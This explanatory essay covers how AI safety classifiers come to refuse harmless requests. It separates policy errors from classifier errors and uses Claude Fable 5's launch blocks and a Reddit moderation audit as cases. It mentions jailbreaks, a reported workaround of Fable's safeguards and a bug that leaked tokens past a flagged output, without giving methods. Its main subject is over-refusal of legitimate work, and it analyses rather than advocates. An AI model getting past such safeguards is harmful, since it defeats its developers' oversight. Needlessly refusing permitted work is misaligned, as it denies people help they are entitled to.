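# Telling specification errors from implementation errors when safety classifiers misfire

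## Policy-following classifiers and the ways they come to refuse wrongly

A safety classifier sorts an AI model's traffic into content the developer allows and content the developer blocks. It runs alongside the model that answers users and usually examines both the user's request and the start of the model's reply. Developers add classifiers because users can find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the model's own training to decline dangerous requests. When the classifier flags a request, the surrounding software either declines it or passes it to a less capable model, a type of block called a fallback.

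Some classifiers sort content by a policy, a set of written rules on which requests or outputs to block and which to allow. Such a classifier can refuse a harmless request for either of two reasons. The policy may cover something its writers never wanted to block, in which case the classifier applied the policy correctly and the rule is at fault. Or the policy may be sound and the classifier may have misapplied it. The user sees the same message in both cases, and so does the developer at first, with little more than a complaint and a log entry to go on. An unwanted refusal is any block that someone with standing to complain says should not have happened, whatever the cause.

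### Two ways to follow a policy

To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and a model learns from the labels. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. Two newer designs use the written rules more directly.

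Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generates training examples from the rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a classifier constitution, a policy written to generate or label training data. Their constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful list, which covers acquiring, producing and weaponising certain internationally controlled chemicals, and a much longer harmless list, which includes the chemistry of baking and the safe storage of household chemicals. Anthropic's shorter public account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

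A language model not trained to refuse then writes requests across the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out the cases where the first model refused anyway. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers add ordinary harmless queries. They train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs on this data.

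Each classifier produces a score, and the output classifier produces a new one after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. If t₁, …, tₖ are the tokens so far, the score estimates p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as the score passes a fixed threshold and cannot reverse that decision, so one high score anywhere in the reply is enough to end it.

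*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that keeps the constitution and the synthetic data but splits the decision into two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute, screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that led to it. Only this second stage can refuse, so a false alarm from the probe alone doesn't block the reply. The new system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, whereas the 2025 system had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Both figures count blocks without separating those that the constitution calls for from those that it doesn't.

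In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models. Each model takes the policy and the content as input, reasons through the policy in writing, and outputs a verdict. Edits to the policy take effect from the next request, whereas in Anthropic's design a new wording has no effect until someone generates new data from it and retrains the classifier. Developers can also read the reasoning, which helps with diagnosis if it reflects how the model reached its verdict. Classifying this way is slower and takes more computation, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. In some domains, OpenAI combines the two approaches for its own products, using small, fast classifiers to pick out content worth reviewing and a reasoning model to apply the policy to it.

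### One refusal, layer by layer

Suppose a rule blocks "help identifying or growing disease-causing organisms" in order to keep a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The classifier blocks questions from three people. A nurse asks what a positive blood culture means (a blood culture is a test in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from a patient's blood). A baker asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive. A teacher asks how laboratories identify bacteria.

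The rule's wording covers the nurse, who wants help identifying what has infected a patient, although the rule's authors didn't want to stop nurses. It doesn't cover the baker, because the starter the baker wants to grow is a live culture of yeasts and bacteria that doesn't cause disease. Careful readers may disagree about the teacher, because "help identifying" could mean help naming the organism in a particular sample, or it could include any explanation of how laboratories identify organisms.

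Several steps lie between what the policy writers wanted and the message on the nurse's screen. The process starts with an aim, which is seldom complete. Writers who were thinking about weapons may not have considered hospital wards at all, and two people who wrote the same rule may have wanted slightly different things. Faults in the aim are hard to establish afterwards unless someone kept notes or can still ask the writers.

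The policy writers then put the rule into words. The wording may cover more than they intended, as in the nurse example, or less, or it may contradict itself. Every later stage inherits such a fault, so even a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would reproduce the fault.

In Anthropic's design, the written rule is then turned into training data, and a sound rule can lose part of its content on the way. Suppose the model that writes the examples illustrates "growing disease-causing organisms" mostly with jars, feeding schedules and warm places, and that no kitchens appear among the harmless examples. The classifier then learns a wider rule than the written one. Sharma and colleagues ran into related problems. Their automated attack generator produced supposedly benign examples that resembled the harmful categories so closely that they added noise, and the team left that data out of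 its later classifiers. Robustness, the ability to catch attacks, was over 40 percent better when the training data included examples from the harmless list than when a generic pool of text was the only benign data.

In OpenAI's design, the corresponding step is the prompt, where a developer might paste an abridged or outdated copy of the policy. Prompts can also add rules. Anthropic's input classifier works inside a fixed prompt, which Sharma and colleagues print in full. It includes an instruction, found on neither of the constitution's lists, to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of content. A hobbyist teaching the model an invented language would therefore be flagged. Anyone who checked the refusal against only the two lists would blame the classifier for a block that the developers had chosen. When diagnosing an error,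 the policy has to include every rule the developers gave the system, wherever they put it.

After that comes the score, and here the fault lies in the classifier itself. There are several well-documented ways for it to arise.

- The classifier may carry over an older idea of harm. Sharma and colleagues got worse results when they started from a model with prior safety training than from a raw one. They suspect that such a model might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, where the constitution draws a finer line around chemical weapons.
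- The subject may be too hard for it. The same classifiers blocked 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder one. The team counted all of these blocks as false positives, on the assumption that neither the text of the constitution nor its aim covers exam questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.
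- A stray word may tip the balance. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high value could condemn a whole exchange.

A model that reads the policy afresh each time avoids some of these problems but has others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models conversations, each with a policy of about twenty rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. Some rules were distractors, which were on the same topic as the conversation but were not broken by it. For instance, one conversation touches on location data, but the rule concerns recommending that someone publish a person's exact coordinates, which the chatbot never does. A model that matches on surface resemblance will apply that rule anyway. This is presumably what happened with the baker's question, which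 is full of words like "culture", "feed" and "grow". Harder versions of the test added exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that tighten them.

The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 percent when they included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9 percent when the researchers rewrote the policies using entirely fictional concepts. One mistake among twenty rules makes the whole answer wrong, so the error rate for single decisions is lower than these figures suggest. The drop from 54.0 to 35.3 percent matters for unwanted refusals because a classifier that overlooks an exception will block the people the exception was meant to allow.

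The developer chooses the score threshold above which the system refuses. In one experiment, for example, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the system would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. If the nurse's question gets a middling score, the system will refuse it under a strict threshold but not under a lax one. A strict threshold may be a miscalibration, or the developer may have chosen it to create a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through.

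Finally, ordinary software has to carry out the verdict by stopping the reply or rerouting the request, and that software can also fail. In the 2025 trials, one outside tester appeared to have broken the defences completely, until Sharma and colleagues found a flaw in the deployment software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the output. A similar bug could just as well block a request that the classifier had scored low.

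### Kinds of error

A specification error occurs when the policy, correctly applied, gives a result that its authors would not want on reflection. An implementation error occurs when the policy gives the right result but the classifier gives a different one. A transmission error is an implementation error in which part of a correct policy was lost on the way into training data, prompts or the guidance for human reviewers. Refusing the nurse was a specification error, and refusing the baker was an implementation error. The baker's case is also a transmission error if the harmless examples about fermentation were lost from the data, but not if they were present and the classifier failed to learn from them.

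These definitions use two standards, the text of the policy and the aim of its authors, and the term "false positive" doesn't specify which one a speaker means. The block on the nurse is a false positive by the policy's aim but a true positive by its text. An engineer who measures the classifier against labels drawn from the text will count this block as correct, and could report a low error rate even if many nurses complained about being blocked.

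Specification errors come in several forms. An overbroad rule has general terms that cover more than its purpose requires, as when "identifying" includes every diagnosis of an infection. A rule with a missing exception has reasonable general terms but lacks a clause for some group or situation, such as clinical care. The nurse's case fits either description, and choosing between them is largely a matter of choosing a repair. The policy's writers can narrow the word "identifying" or keep it and add a clause for patient care.

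In the teacher's case, the policy is ambiguous because its wording supports both blocking and allowing the same request. This is a specification error only if the policy's writers did not intend the ambiguity. They may have left a term vague on purpose so that whoever applies it can use judgement.

In a conflict, two clauses give opposite results. The chemical-weapons constitution of Sharma and colleagues seems to contain a small one. Its harmful list includes data on how to access chemical laboratories, and its harmless list includes accessing a college laboratory. A student who asks how to get into the college's chemistry laboratory falls under both entries, and nothing in the two lists settles which prevails. (A sensible reader would let the student through, but that reader would be drawing on the aim and not on the text.)

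An outdated rule was right when it was written but no longer is. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A launch rule would be outdated if it stayed in force after the company learned that the risk was small.

### Older versions of the distinction

Software engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification describes the right product. In the 1980s Barry Boehm phrased the two as "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" An implementation error is a failure of verification, and a specification error is a failure of validation.

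*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the idea to AI, with "did I build the right system?" as the test of validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again lists validating the desired behaviour and verifying that a system meets its specification as separate areas of research. The 2025 edition measures a specification against the needs of the user, the developer or society, which is a wider standard than what a rule's writers intend after careful thought. If the people who wrote the organism rule thought hard about nurses and decided to block them anyway, the nurse might well have a grievance, and society might agree, but the rule would contain no specification error as defined here, because it would do what its writers wanted.

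A closer precedent comes from DeepMind, where Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues in 2018 distinguished the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they build into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the three levels with a non-technical example. An organisation's leaders want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year. The employees attend but mostly ignore it.

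On this scheme, a specification error is a gap between the ideal and the design, which is how *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines misspecification, and an implementation error is a gap between the design and the revealed behaviour. The scheme does not exactly fit a classifier trained from a constitution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) identifies the design with the scoring function that developers use in training, and for such a classifier that function measures agreement with the labels on the synthetic examples, not with the constitution. Strictly, then, a clause lost between the constitution and the examples is a gap between ideal and design, even though developers can repair it without changing the constitution. That is why transmission errors have their own name and are placed on the implementation side.

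The same paper warns that training data can be entirely correct and still fit more than one rule. If every live culture in the data is dangerous, "block disease-causing organisms" and "block live cultures" fit the data equally well, and the difference shows only when the classifier encounters a harmless culture, such as a baker's yeast.

A single output shows little about why a model made an error. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. This is the reverse of an unwanted refusal, but the same logic applies. *Goal Misgeneralization* first suggests that the model had learned the wrong lesson from sound ratings, because it had trained mainly on innocuous questions, where an informative answer was always right. It then suggests that the ratings themselves may have rewarded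 such answers, because the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. The paper does not choose between these explanations.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the team thinks the classifier made a mistake when it refused the nurse's question. The team would naturally generate more examples from the rule and retrain. But the rule covers the nurse's question, so the new examples will label questions about blood cultures as harmful, and the retrained classifier will block them with more confidence than before. If the team draws its test labels from the same rule, the classifier's measured accuracy will also improve, which will falsely reassure the team.

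If the team wrongly blames the rule for the refusal of the baker's request, somebody may rewrite a sound rule until the complaints stop, perhaps by striking out "growing". The baker would then get an answer, but so would a person who wants to grow anthrax. A milder rewrite would add an exception for sourdough, but a person or model reading the policy later could reasonably infer that it was meant to block every kind of fermentation it didn't mention. Makers of yogurt and kimchi would then be worse off than before. The temptation to rewrite the rule is greater with a model that reads the policy at each request, because editing a sentence takes a minute and retraining a classifier takes longer.

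Sharma and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that they could reduce false positives in Anthropic's design by taking topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly refused, adding them to the constitution's harmless list, and retraining. The constitution in that design both sets the rules and guides the generation of training examples, so an edit can change the examples without changing a rule. For example, an entry for baking under "harmless" need not change what the organism rule covers. It restates an existing limit and adds kitchens to the training data. Editing the constitution to fix what may be a fault of the classifier seems to go against the principle of leaving a good policy alone, but the harm comes when the edit also changes which requests a rule covers.

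A refusal may require fixing both the rule and the classifier. The classifier might have blocked the nurse because the rule covers diagnosis, or because the word "culture" triggers a refusal wherever it appears. If the word was the cause, the refusal matched the rule by coincidence, and rewriting the rule will not get the nurse an answer.

Outsiders are badly placed to tell these causes apart. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system passed certain requests on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and copying models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), the computer scientist Rob Patro describes one such case. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from sequencing data, and asked the model to help rewrite it in another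 programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro wanted to know why and, like others, suspected that the classifier was badly calibrated.

Anthropic may have intended the refusal that looked to Patro like a malfunction. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, states that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that legitimate users would suffer. Patro's guess was still a natural one, because a request to translate software from one language to another is not ordinarily a request for help with biology, and a classifier might well misread the vocabulary of genetics.

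## Refusals the developer intended: safety margins and thresholds

Patro's case is a reason to ask whether an unwanted refusal was an error at all before asking whether the rule or the classifier was at fault. A developer can write exactly the rule it wants, train a classifier that follows the rule closely, and still turn away people it believes are harmless, because it sees no other way to stop someone dangerous. Those people may be right to object to the policy, but nothing has malfunctioned, and an engineer who treats the refusal as a bug and fixes it will be undoing the developer's decision.

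### The arithmetic of a cautious threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each request a probability p that answering it would help someone do harm. Let L be the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a benign one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of pL, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

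pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(c + L).

If a miss and a needless refusal are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the system should block whatever is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 999 times as bad, so that L = 999c, the threshold falls to c/(1000c), or 0.1 percent.

At that threshold, the system should block a request that is 99 percent likely to be benign, because its p of 1 percent is ten times that level. Out of a thousand such requests, 990 are benign and ten are harmful. Blocking them all produces a loss of 990c, while answering them all produces a loss of 9,990c. Given those losses, blocking is correct even though 99 percent of the people blocked have done nothing wrong. The system should answer a request that is 99.95 percent likely to be benign, because its p of 0.05 percent is below the threshold.

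The formula can also be used to infer how a developer weighs the two errors from the requests it chooses to block. A developer who knowingly blocks requests with a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful is acting as if missing a harmful request were at least 9,999 times as bad as a needless refusal. Critics can then argue about that ratio, which is more useful than arguing about whether a particular user looked dangerous. Anthropic's announcements give no figures for the harm from either error. For biology, Anthropic described the harm from misuse only as "potentially catastrophic".

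Both c and L depend on the circumstances. In Anthropic's own apps, a fallback from Fable 5 still gives the user a somewhat weaker answer, which keeps c small. Software that calls the model directly gets only a refusal and a reason code unless its programmer has arranged a substitute, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. A threshold that is easy to defend in a chat app may therefore be too strict for an automated job that stops at the first refusal. L should count only what the answer adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere, so refusing a question that several rival models would answer prevents very little.

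The probability p depends on how finely the classifier can distinguish between questions. In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 biology questions come from people planning harm, and L is still 999c. A classifier that can only recognise biology has to give every question the same p of 0.2 percent. That is above the threshold, so the system refuses them all, including homework questions, for a total loss of 99,800c. A better classifier might separate out 90,000 questions about schoolwork and everyday health, only nine of them from people planning harm. Their p is 0.01 percent, so the system answers them. At the same threshold, it now refuses only the other 10,000. The total loss falls to 18,800c, from nine misses and 9,809 needless refusals.

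This assumes that p is accurate. Attackers disguise their requests, so a score that means "almost certainly harmless" on ordinary traffic may be less reliable when someone has worked for hours to get it. This is another reason to set the threshold lower than the formula suggests.

### Claude Fable 5 from launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the system card published that day, its new classifiers covered attempts to develop rival models as well as the topics that Axios listed. The company had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

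Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks later, explains the reasoning for cybersecurity. Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and users sometimes trick them, Anthropic adds a safety margin and allows only requests that look very clearly safe. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the resulting refusals to frustrate users.

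Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of Fable sessions, but the rate for any one user may be very different. A biologist may see a fallback every day while a novelist never sees one. The figure also doesn't separate the refusals Anthropic wanted from those it didn't. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, which collected complaints the day after launch, reported that the company did not immediately respond when a reporter asked it to quantify refusals.

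One came from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the system refused inputs like "Hello". In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session. The greeting alone was probably not responsible. Programming tools usually send the model background on the user's project with each message, and a disease modeller's project could well contain vocabulary that the biology classifier flags.

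Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, told TechCrunch that a request for secure code led to a downgrade and that the filter seemed to react to any cybersecurity term (*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). A writer at Understanding AI also got a downgrade after asking "What is protein?", though the same question received a normal answer soon afterwards (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

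On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, after learning of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier trained to block the reported workaround.

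The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic had announced in advance. A programmer whose debugging session it blocked in July had therefore encountered a known side effect. Nobody at Anthropic wanted to stop that session, but the company had decided to accept some refusals of that kind.

### What the cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block

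After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to stop. The list divides requests into four categories. It uses the term "exploit" for code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and "penetration testing" for attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
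| Prohibited use | Ransomware; developing malware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
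| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; education | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Besides crimes, the prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software. Anthropic prohibits these because they can do great harm and turn up often in real attacks. To tell a professional from an intruder in the high-risk category, a classifier would have to verify who is asking and with whose authorisation. It can't verify either from the text of a conversation, so it is supposed to block honest penetration testers too.

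Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. If they could, a refusal does little to hinder attackers but considerably hinders the people trying to fix the software, which is the point made above about L.

### Two complaints, two diagnoses

The Register reported that Fable 5 had blocked an edit to the résumé of an application security architect, someone who designs software to withstand attack. Résumé editing isn't on the list, and the nearest entries, high-level descriptions of cyber activity and professional certifications, are both in the benign category. The list was published several weeks after the complaint, but the launch-day system card supports the same reading. It describes the cybersecurity blocks as aimed at potentially harmful offensive uses, including dual-use ones, and editing a résumé is clearly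 not one of those uses.

The policy allows the edit and the classifier blocked it, so the refusal is an implementation error, even if the developer accepted that some mistakes like this would happen. The résumé's content probably caused it, because a security architect's work history will mention attacks and vulnerabilities in nearly every line. The enlarged margin may have contributed, since a smaller misjudgement is enough to cause a block when the threshold is lower.

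The second complaint concerns vulnerability scans. The day after launch, the Protos article *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the system redirected users to Opus 4.8 when they asked Fable 5 to audit smart contracts, the programs that run cryptocurrency services. Joseph Delong, chief executive of Colossus Pay, complained that the model wouldn't even look at the code.

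An audit of this kind is a search for vulnerabilities, so it belongs to one of the two dual-use categories. Which one depends on whether other models could find the same flaws, but the classifier must allow or block the request before anyone has run the search and found out. The refusal is consistent with the policy in both cases. Anthropic intends to block audits that would find flaws only Fable can find, and although it allows many requests that would find ordinary flaws, it blocks many others as a safety margin.

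Delong's objection is therefore to the policy, and retraining the classifier to follow that policy better would not have helped. The objection may have been reasonable. Anthropic later changed the policy so that Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

### Forty-three blocked exam questions

Complaints reach the press because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often a classifier refuses or on what subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, was more systematic. It appeared without an author's name on a site with the handle seconds0. The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Fable 5 received them through Claude Code and was asked only for the letter of the right answer. Opus 4.8 got the same questions as a control.

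Opus answered all 120 questions. Fable's safeguards blocked 43, or 36 percent. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection among giraffes, as well as 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The write-up calls this pattern a "mis-fire" and cites the biology result as the clearest sign, because the classifier blocked introductory teaching material more often than virology, which was presumably its target. But if Anthropic was blocking almost all biology on purpose, as it later stated, a working classifier should block 15 out of 15, and the four virology questions that got through are what need explaining. To the anonymous tester, the classifier seemed unable to distinguish harmless biology from dangerous biology, but Anthropic knew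 it was very broad. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

Anthropic made that statement about biology in August, and an explanation given two months after an embarrassing result deserves some suspicion. The system card removes most of that suspicion, because it was published on launch day, before the complaints, and already describes classifiers that trigger on whole topics, with precision left for later. It also lists chemistry, which the August statement doesn't cover.

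The error message probably contributed to the misunderstanding. Claude Code displayed a notice that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". A student who reads that after asking about giraffes will naturally conclude that the software is broken. A notice that Fable 5 was not yet available for biology would have described the situation better.

The numbers support only modest conclusions. The first 15 questions of a subject are not a random sample, and the test used a single client and recorded the classifier at one moment. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that this last limitation applies to every score measured with the safeguards on, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The gap between biology and virology is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the classifier blocked the two subjects equally often, all four unblocked questions would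 fall in the same subject about one time in ten.

None of the 15 computer security exam questions triggered the filter. This fits the category list, which puts education under benign use, and counts against the simplest version of Suiche's theory, that any word from the field is enough to trigger the filter. The test didn't include requests for code, so the filter could still respond to vocabulary in those.

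### What Anthropic means by "false positive"

The giraffe question and the résumé edit were equally harmless, and a user would call both refusals false positives. Anthropic's documents use the term in at least three senses, and the two refusals are classified differently under them.

In the post with the four categories, Anthropic explains false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". In this sense, every benign request blocked in the safety margin is a false positive, even if the developer intended to block it.

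The August post on biology gives a second definition of a false positive, in which classifiers "fire on out-of-scope content". Under this definition, a block is a false positive if the policy doesn't cover the request. But the same post also applies the term to blocks on very low-risk requests inside the safety margin and to the launch-day blocks on biology. The developer intended those blocks, so they can be false positives only in the first sense.

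Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a third definition, "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which depends on the developer's intention. It will often agree with the second definition, but not when the developer has knowingly set the classifier to block more than the content they are worried about, as with a safety margin.

The blocked giraffe question was a false positive under the first definition but not under the third, because Anthropic intended the block. The same is true of a smart-contract audit requested by the contract's honest owner. The résumé edit is a false positive under all three definitions, so it is the only one of these cases that clearly calls for work on the classifier.

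These differences affect any comparison of error rates. A developer can reduce false positives in the third sense by making the classifier more accurate, or by declaring that it meant to block those requests all along, which doesn't help users. The Fable 5.1 system card reports a wider safety margin and fewer false positives in the same paragraph. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling requests apart or, on paper, if the developer stopped counting refusals inside the margin as false positives. Readers need to know what the developer counted and against which standard.

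### Whether a margin can excuse any mistake

A serious objection is that once a developer has announced a safety margin, it can use that margin to explain any refusal users complain about, whether the classifier blocked a debugging session or "Hello". The developer doesn't need to be dishonest to do this, because a busy team will find it easy to believe that an embarrassing refusal was intended. Such an announcement can also commit a company to very little. Anthropic's help page tells users in one sentence that Fable 5 can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks and that they "should expect high fallback rates", so no single refusal could contradict it.

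A published list of categories is a good reply because it commits the developer before the next complaint. Anthropic has classed debugging and secure coding as benign in writing. If its classifier keeps blocking them often, outsiders can show that it fails the company's own standard, even if the company cites caution.

Anthropic made a measurement of this kind for the Fable 5.1 system card. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive, and compared how often different safeguards blocked those sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Because the sessions were the same for each model, this is evidence that the improvement didn't come from relabelling. The result depends on the grading model having interpreted the policy correctly,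 and Anthropic was evaluating its own safeguards.

The reply is weaker for the other categories. For low-risk dual use, Anthropic expects to allow "many" requests and to block "a large fraction", but almost any block rate would fit both descriptions. A percentage would make the claim testable. Even in the benign category, the list describes blocks as likely to be false positives "as part of the safety margin". If the margin can extend into a category that the classifiers aren't meant to block, critics can fault Anthropic for its rate of refusals there but not for any individual refusal. Anthropic also warns that the list can change, so critics should judge a refusal by the version in force that day.

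The developer has a better test because it can see the scores. If the margin caused a refusal, the request should have scored between the strict threshold now in use and the laxer one the developer would have chosen without a margin. A résumé that scored far above both thresholds would have been blocked even without a margin, so the classifier misread it. This test works only when the margin consists of a lower threshold. If the developer instead built the margin into the training data by labelling borderline requests as harmful, the classifier will give those requests high scores too, and the developer will have to check the labels to find out what it intended.

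## Testing whether the written rule supports the refusal

A classifier's scores can show whether a safety margin caused a refusal, but not whether the policy called for it. To find that out, someone has to try to derive the refusal from the written rule. If it follows from the rule's words, the complaint is about the policy. Otherwise, the fault lies in the classifier or somewhere between the rule and the classifier.

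An April 2026 study of Reddit moderation turned this test into a procedure, called the Defensibility Framework, that a language model can run on thousands of decisions. The procedure was a response to the usual way of grading moderation systems, which counts every disagreement with human moderators as an error. When a rule leaves room for both outcomes, the system and the moderator can disagree without either misreading it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) similarly argues that some items given to AI graders have several correct ratings, and that ignoring this can change which grader looks best.

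### The audit, step by step

The framework uses one model to decide whether a post stays up and another, the auditor, to check that decision. The auditor isn't asked what it would have done. It receives the post, the rules that apply to it, a set of the community's past decisions, and the decision under review. It then writes its answer in a fixed order:

1. a chain of reasoning from the rules to the decision;
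2. the rule on which the decision rests;
3. the weight of the past decisions (high, medium or low);
4. the inverse check, a yes or no on whether the rules could also support the opposite decision;
5. a level of defensibility.

A decision is robustly defensible if the rules clearly lead to it, plausibly defensible if they support it but leave room for another outcome, and indefensible if it doesn't follow from them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar distinction between a rule's settled core and its uncertain penumbra. The auditor has to commit to a particular rule before it reaches a verdict, because a language model writes one token at a time and what it has already written affects what comes next.

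Here is how a careful auditor would treat the three refusals under the rule against "help identifying or growing disease-causing organisms".

| Refused request | Does the rule support refusing? | Could it support answering? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: what does a positive blood culture mean? | Yes, the nurse wants help identifying an infection | No | Robustly defensible |
| Teacher: how do laboratories identify bacteria? | Yes, if "help identifying" includes general explanations | Yes, if it means naming the organism in a particular sample | Plausibly defensible |
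| Baker: how do I keep a sourdough starter alive? | No, a starter doesn't cause disease | Yes | Indefensible |

The baker's case goes to the engineers as an implementation error. The teacher's case goes to the policy writers, who can say whether they meant to leave the question open. The audit finds nothing wrong with refusing the nurse.

These verdicts are reliable only if the policy text the auditor receives is complete and specific. If it leaves out a rule the developers put only in the prompt, such as Anthropic's instruction about invented languages, the auditor will call an intended refusal indefensible. If it is as loose as Anthropic's wording on low-risk dual use, it will support either outcome for almost any request, and the audit will find almost no errors.

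### Two indexes, and an overlap between them

The study summarises a set of N audited decisions with two numbers:

Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible + plausibly defensible decisions) / N

Ambiguity Index = (decisions for which the inverse check gives "yes") / N

For the three refusals above, both indexes are two thirds, but only the teacher's case is ambiguous. The baker's case also counts towards the Ambiguity Index because the rule supports answering the baker, which just means the refusal was wrong.

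The same thing happens on a large scale in the Reddit data. The inverse check returned "yes" for 1.7 to 2.9 percent of robustly defensible decisions, 58.8 to 61.4 percent of plausibly defensible ones, and 86.1 to 90.5 percent of indefensible ones. The last figure is expected because there are only two possible decisions, so when one is plainly wrong the other is usually right.

The published figures allow an estimate of how much this inflates the index. In a random sample of nearly 27,000 decisions, the Ambiguity Index was 22.2 percent and 7.7 percent of decisions were indefensible. The indefensible decisions therefore contributed between

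0.077 × 0.861 ≈ 6.6 points and 0.077 × 0.905 ≈ 7.0 points.

About 30 percent of the measured ambiguity comes from decisions that the auditor classed as errors. If the index covered only defensible decisions, it would be roughly (22.2 − 6.8)/92.3, or 17 percent.

The correction matters more when a team uses the index to choose a repair. The researchers sorted 270 communities into three groups. One group of 40, called "Policy Gaps", had a Defensibility Index of 67.7 percent and an Ambiguity Index of 36.0 percent. Another group of 65, called "Normative Complexity", had 92.2 and 23.0 percent. The higher ambiguity in the "Policy Gaps" group seems to come mostly from indefensible decisions, which made up about a third of its total and, at the rates above, would account for some 28 of the 36 points. Among defensible decisions alone, ambiguity is about 11 percent in the "Policy Gaps" group and 17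 percent in the other, which reverses the order. This assumes that the inverse check behaves in these communities as it did elsewhere, which may not be exactly right. The name "Policy Gaps" could lead moderators to rewrite their rules, when most of the trouble seems to lie in how the model applied them. The study's caption for the group also mentions reasoning failures.

### What 193,000 decisions showed

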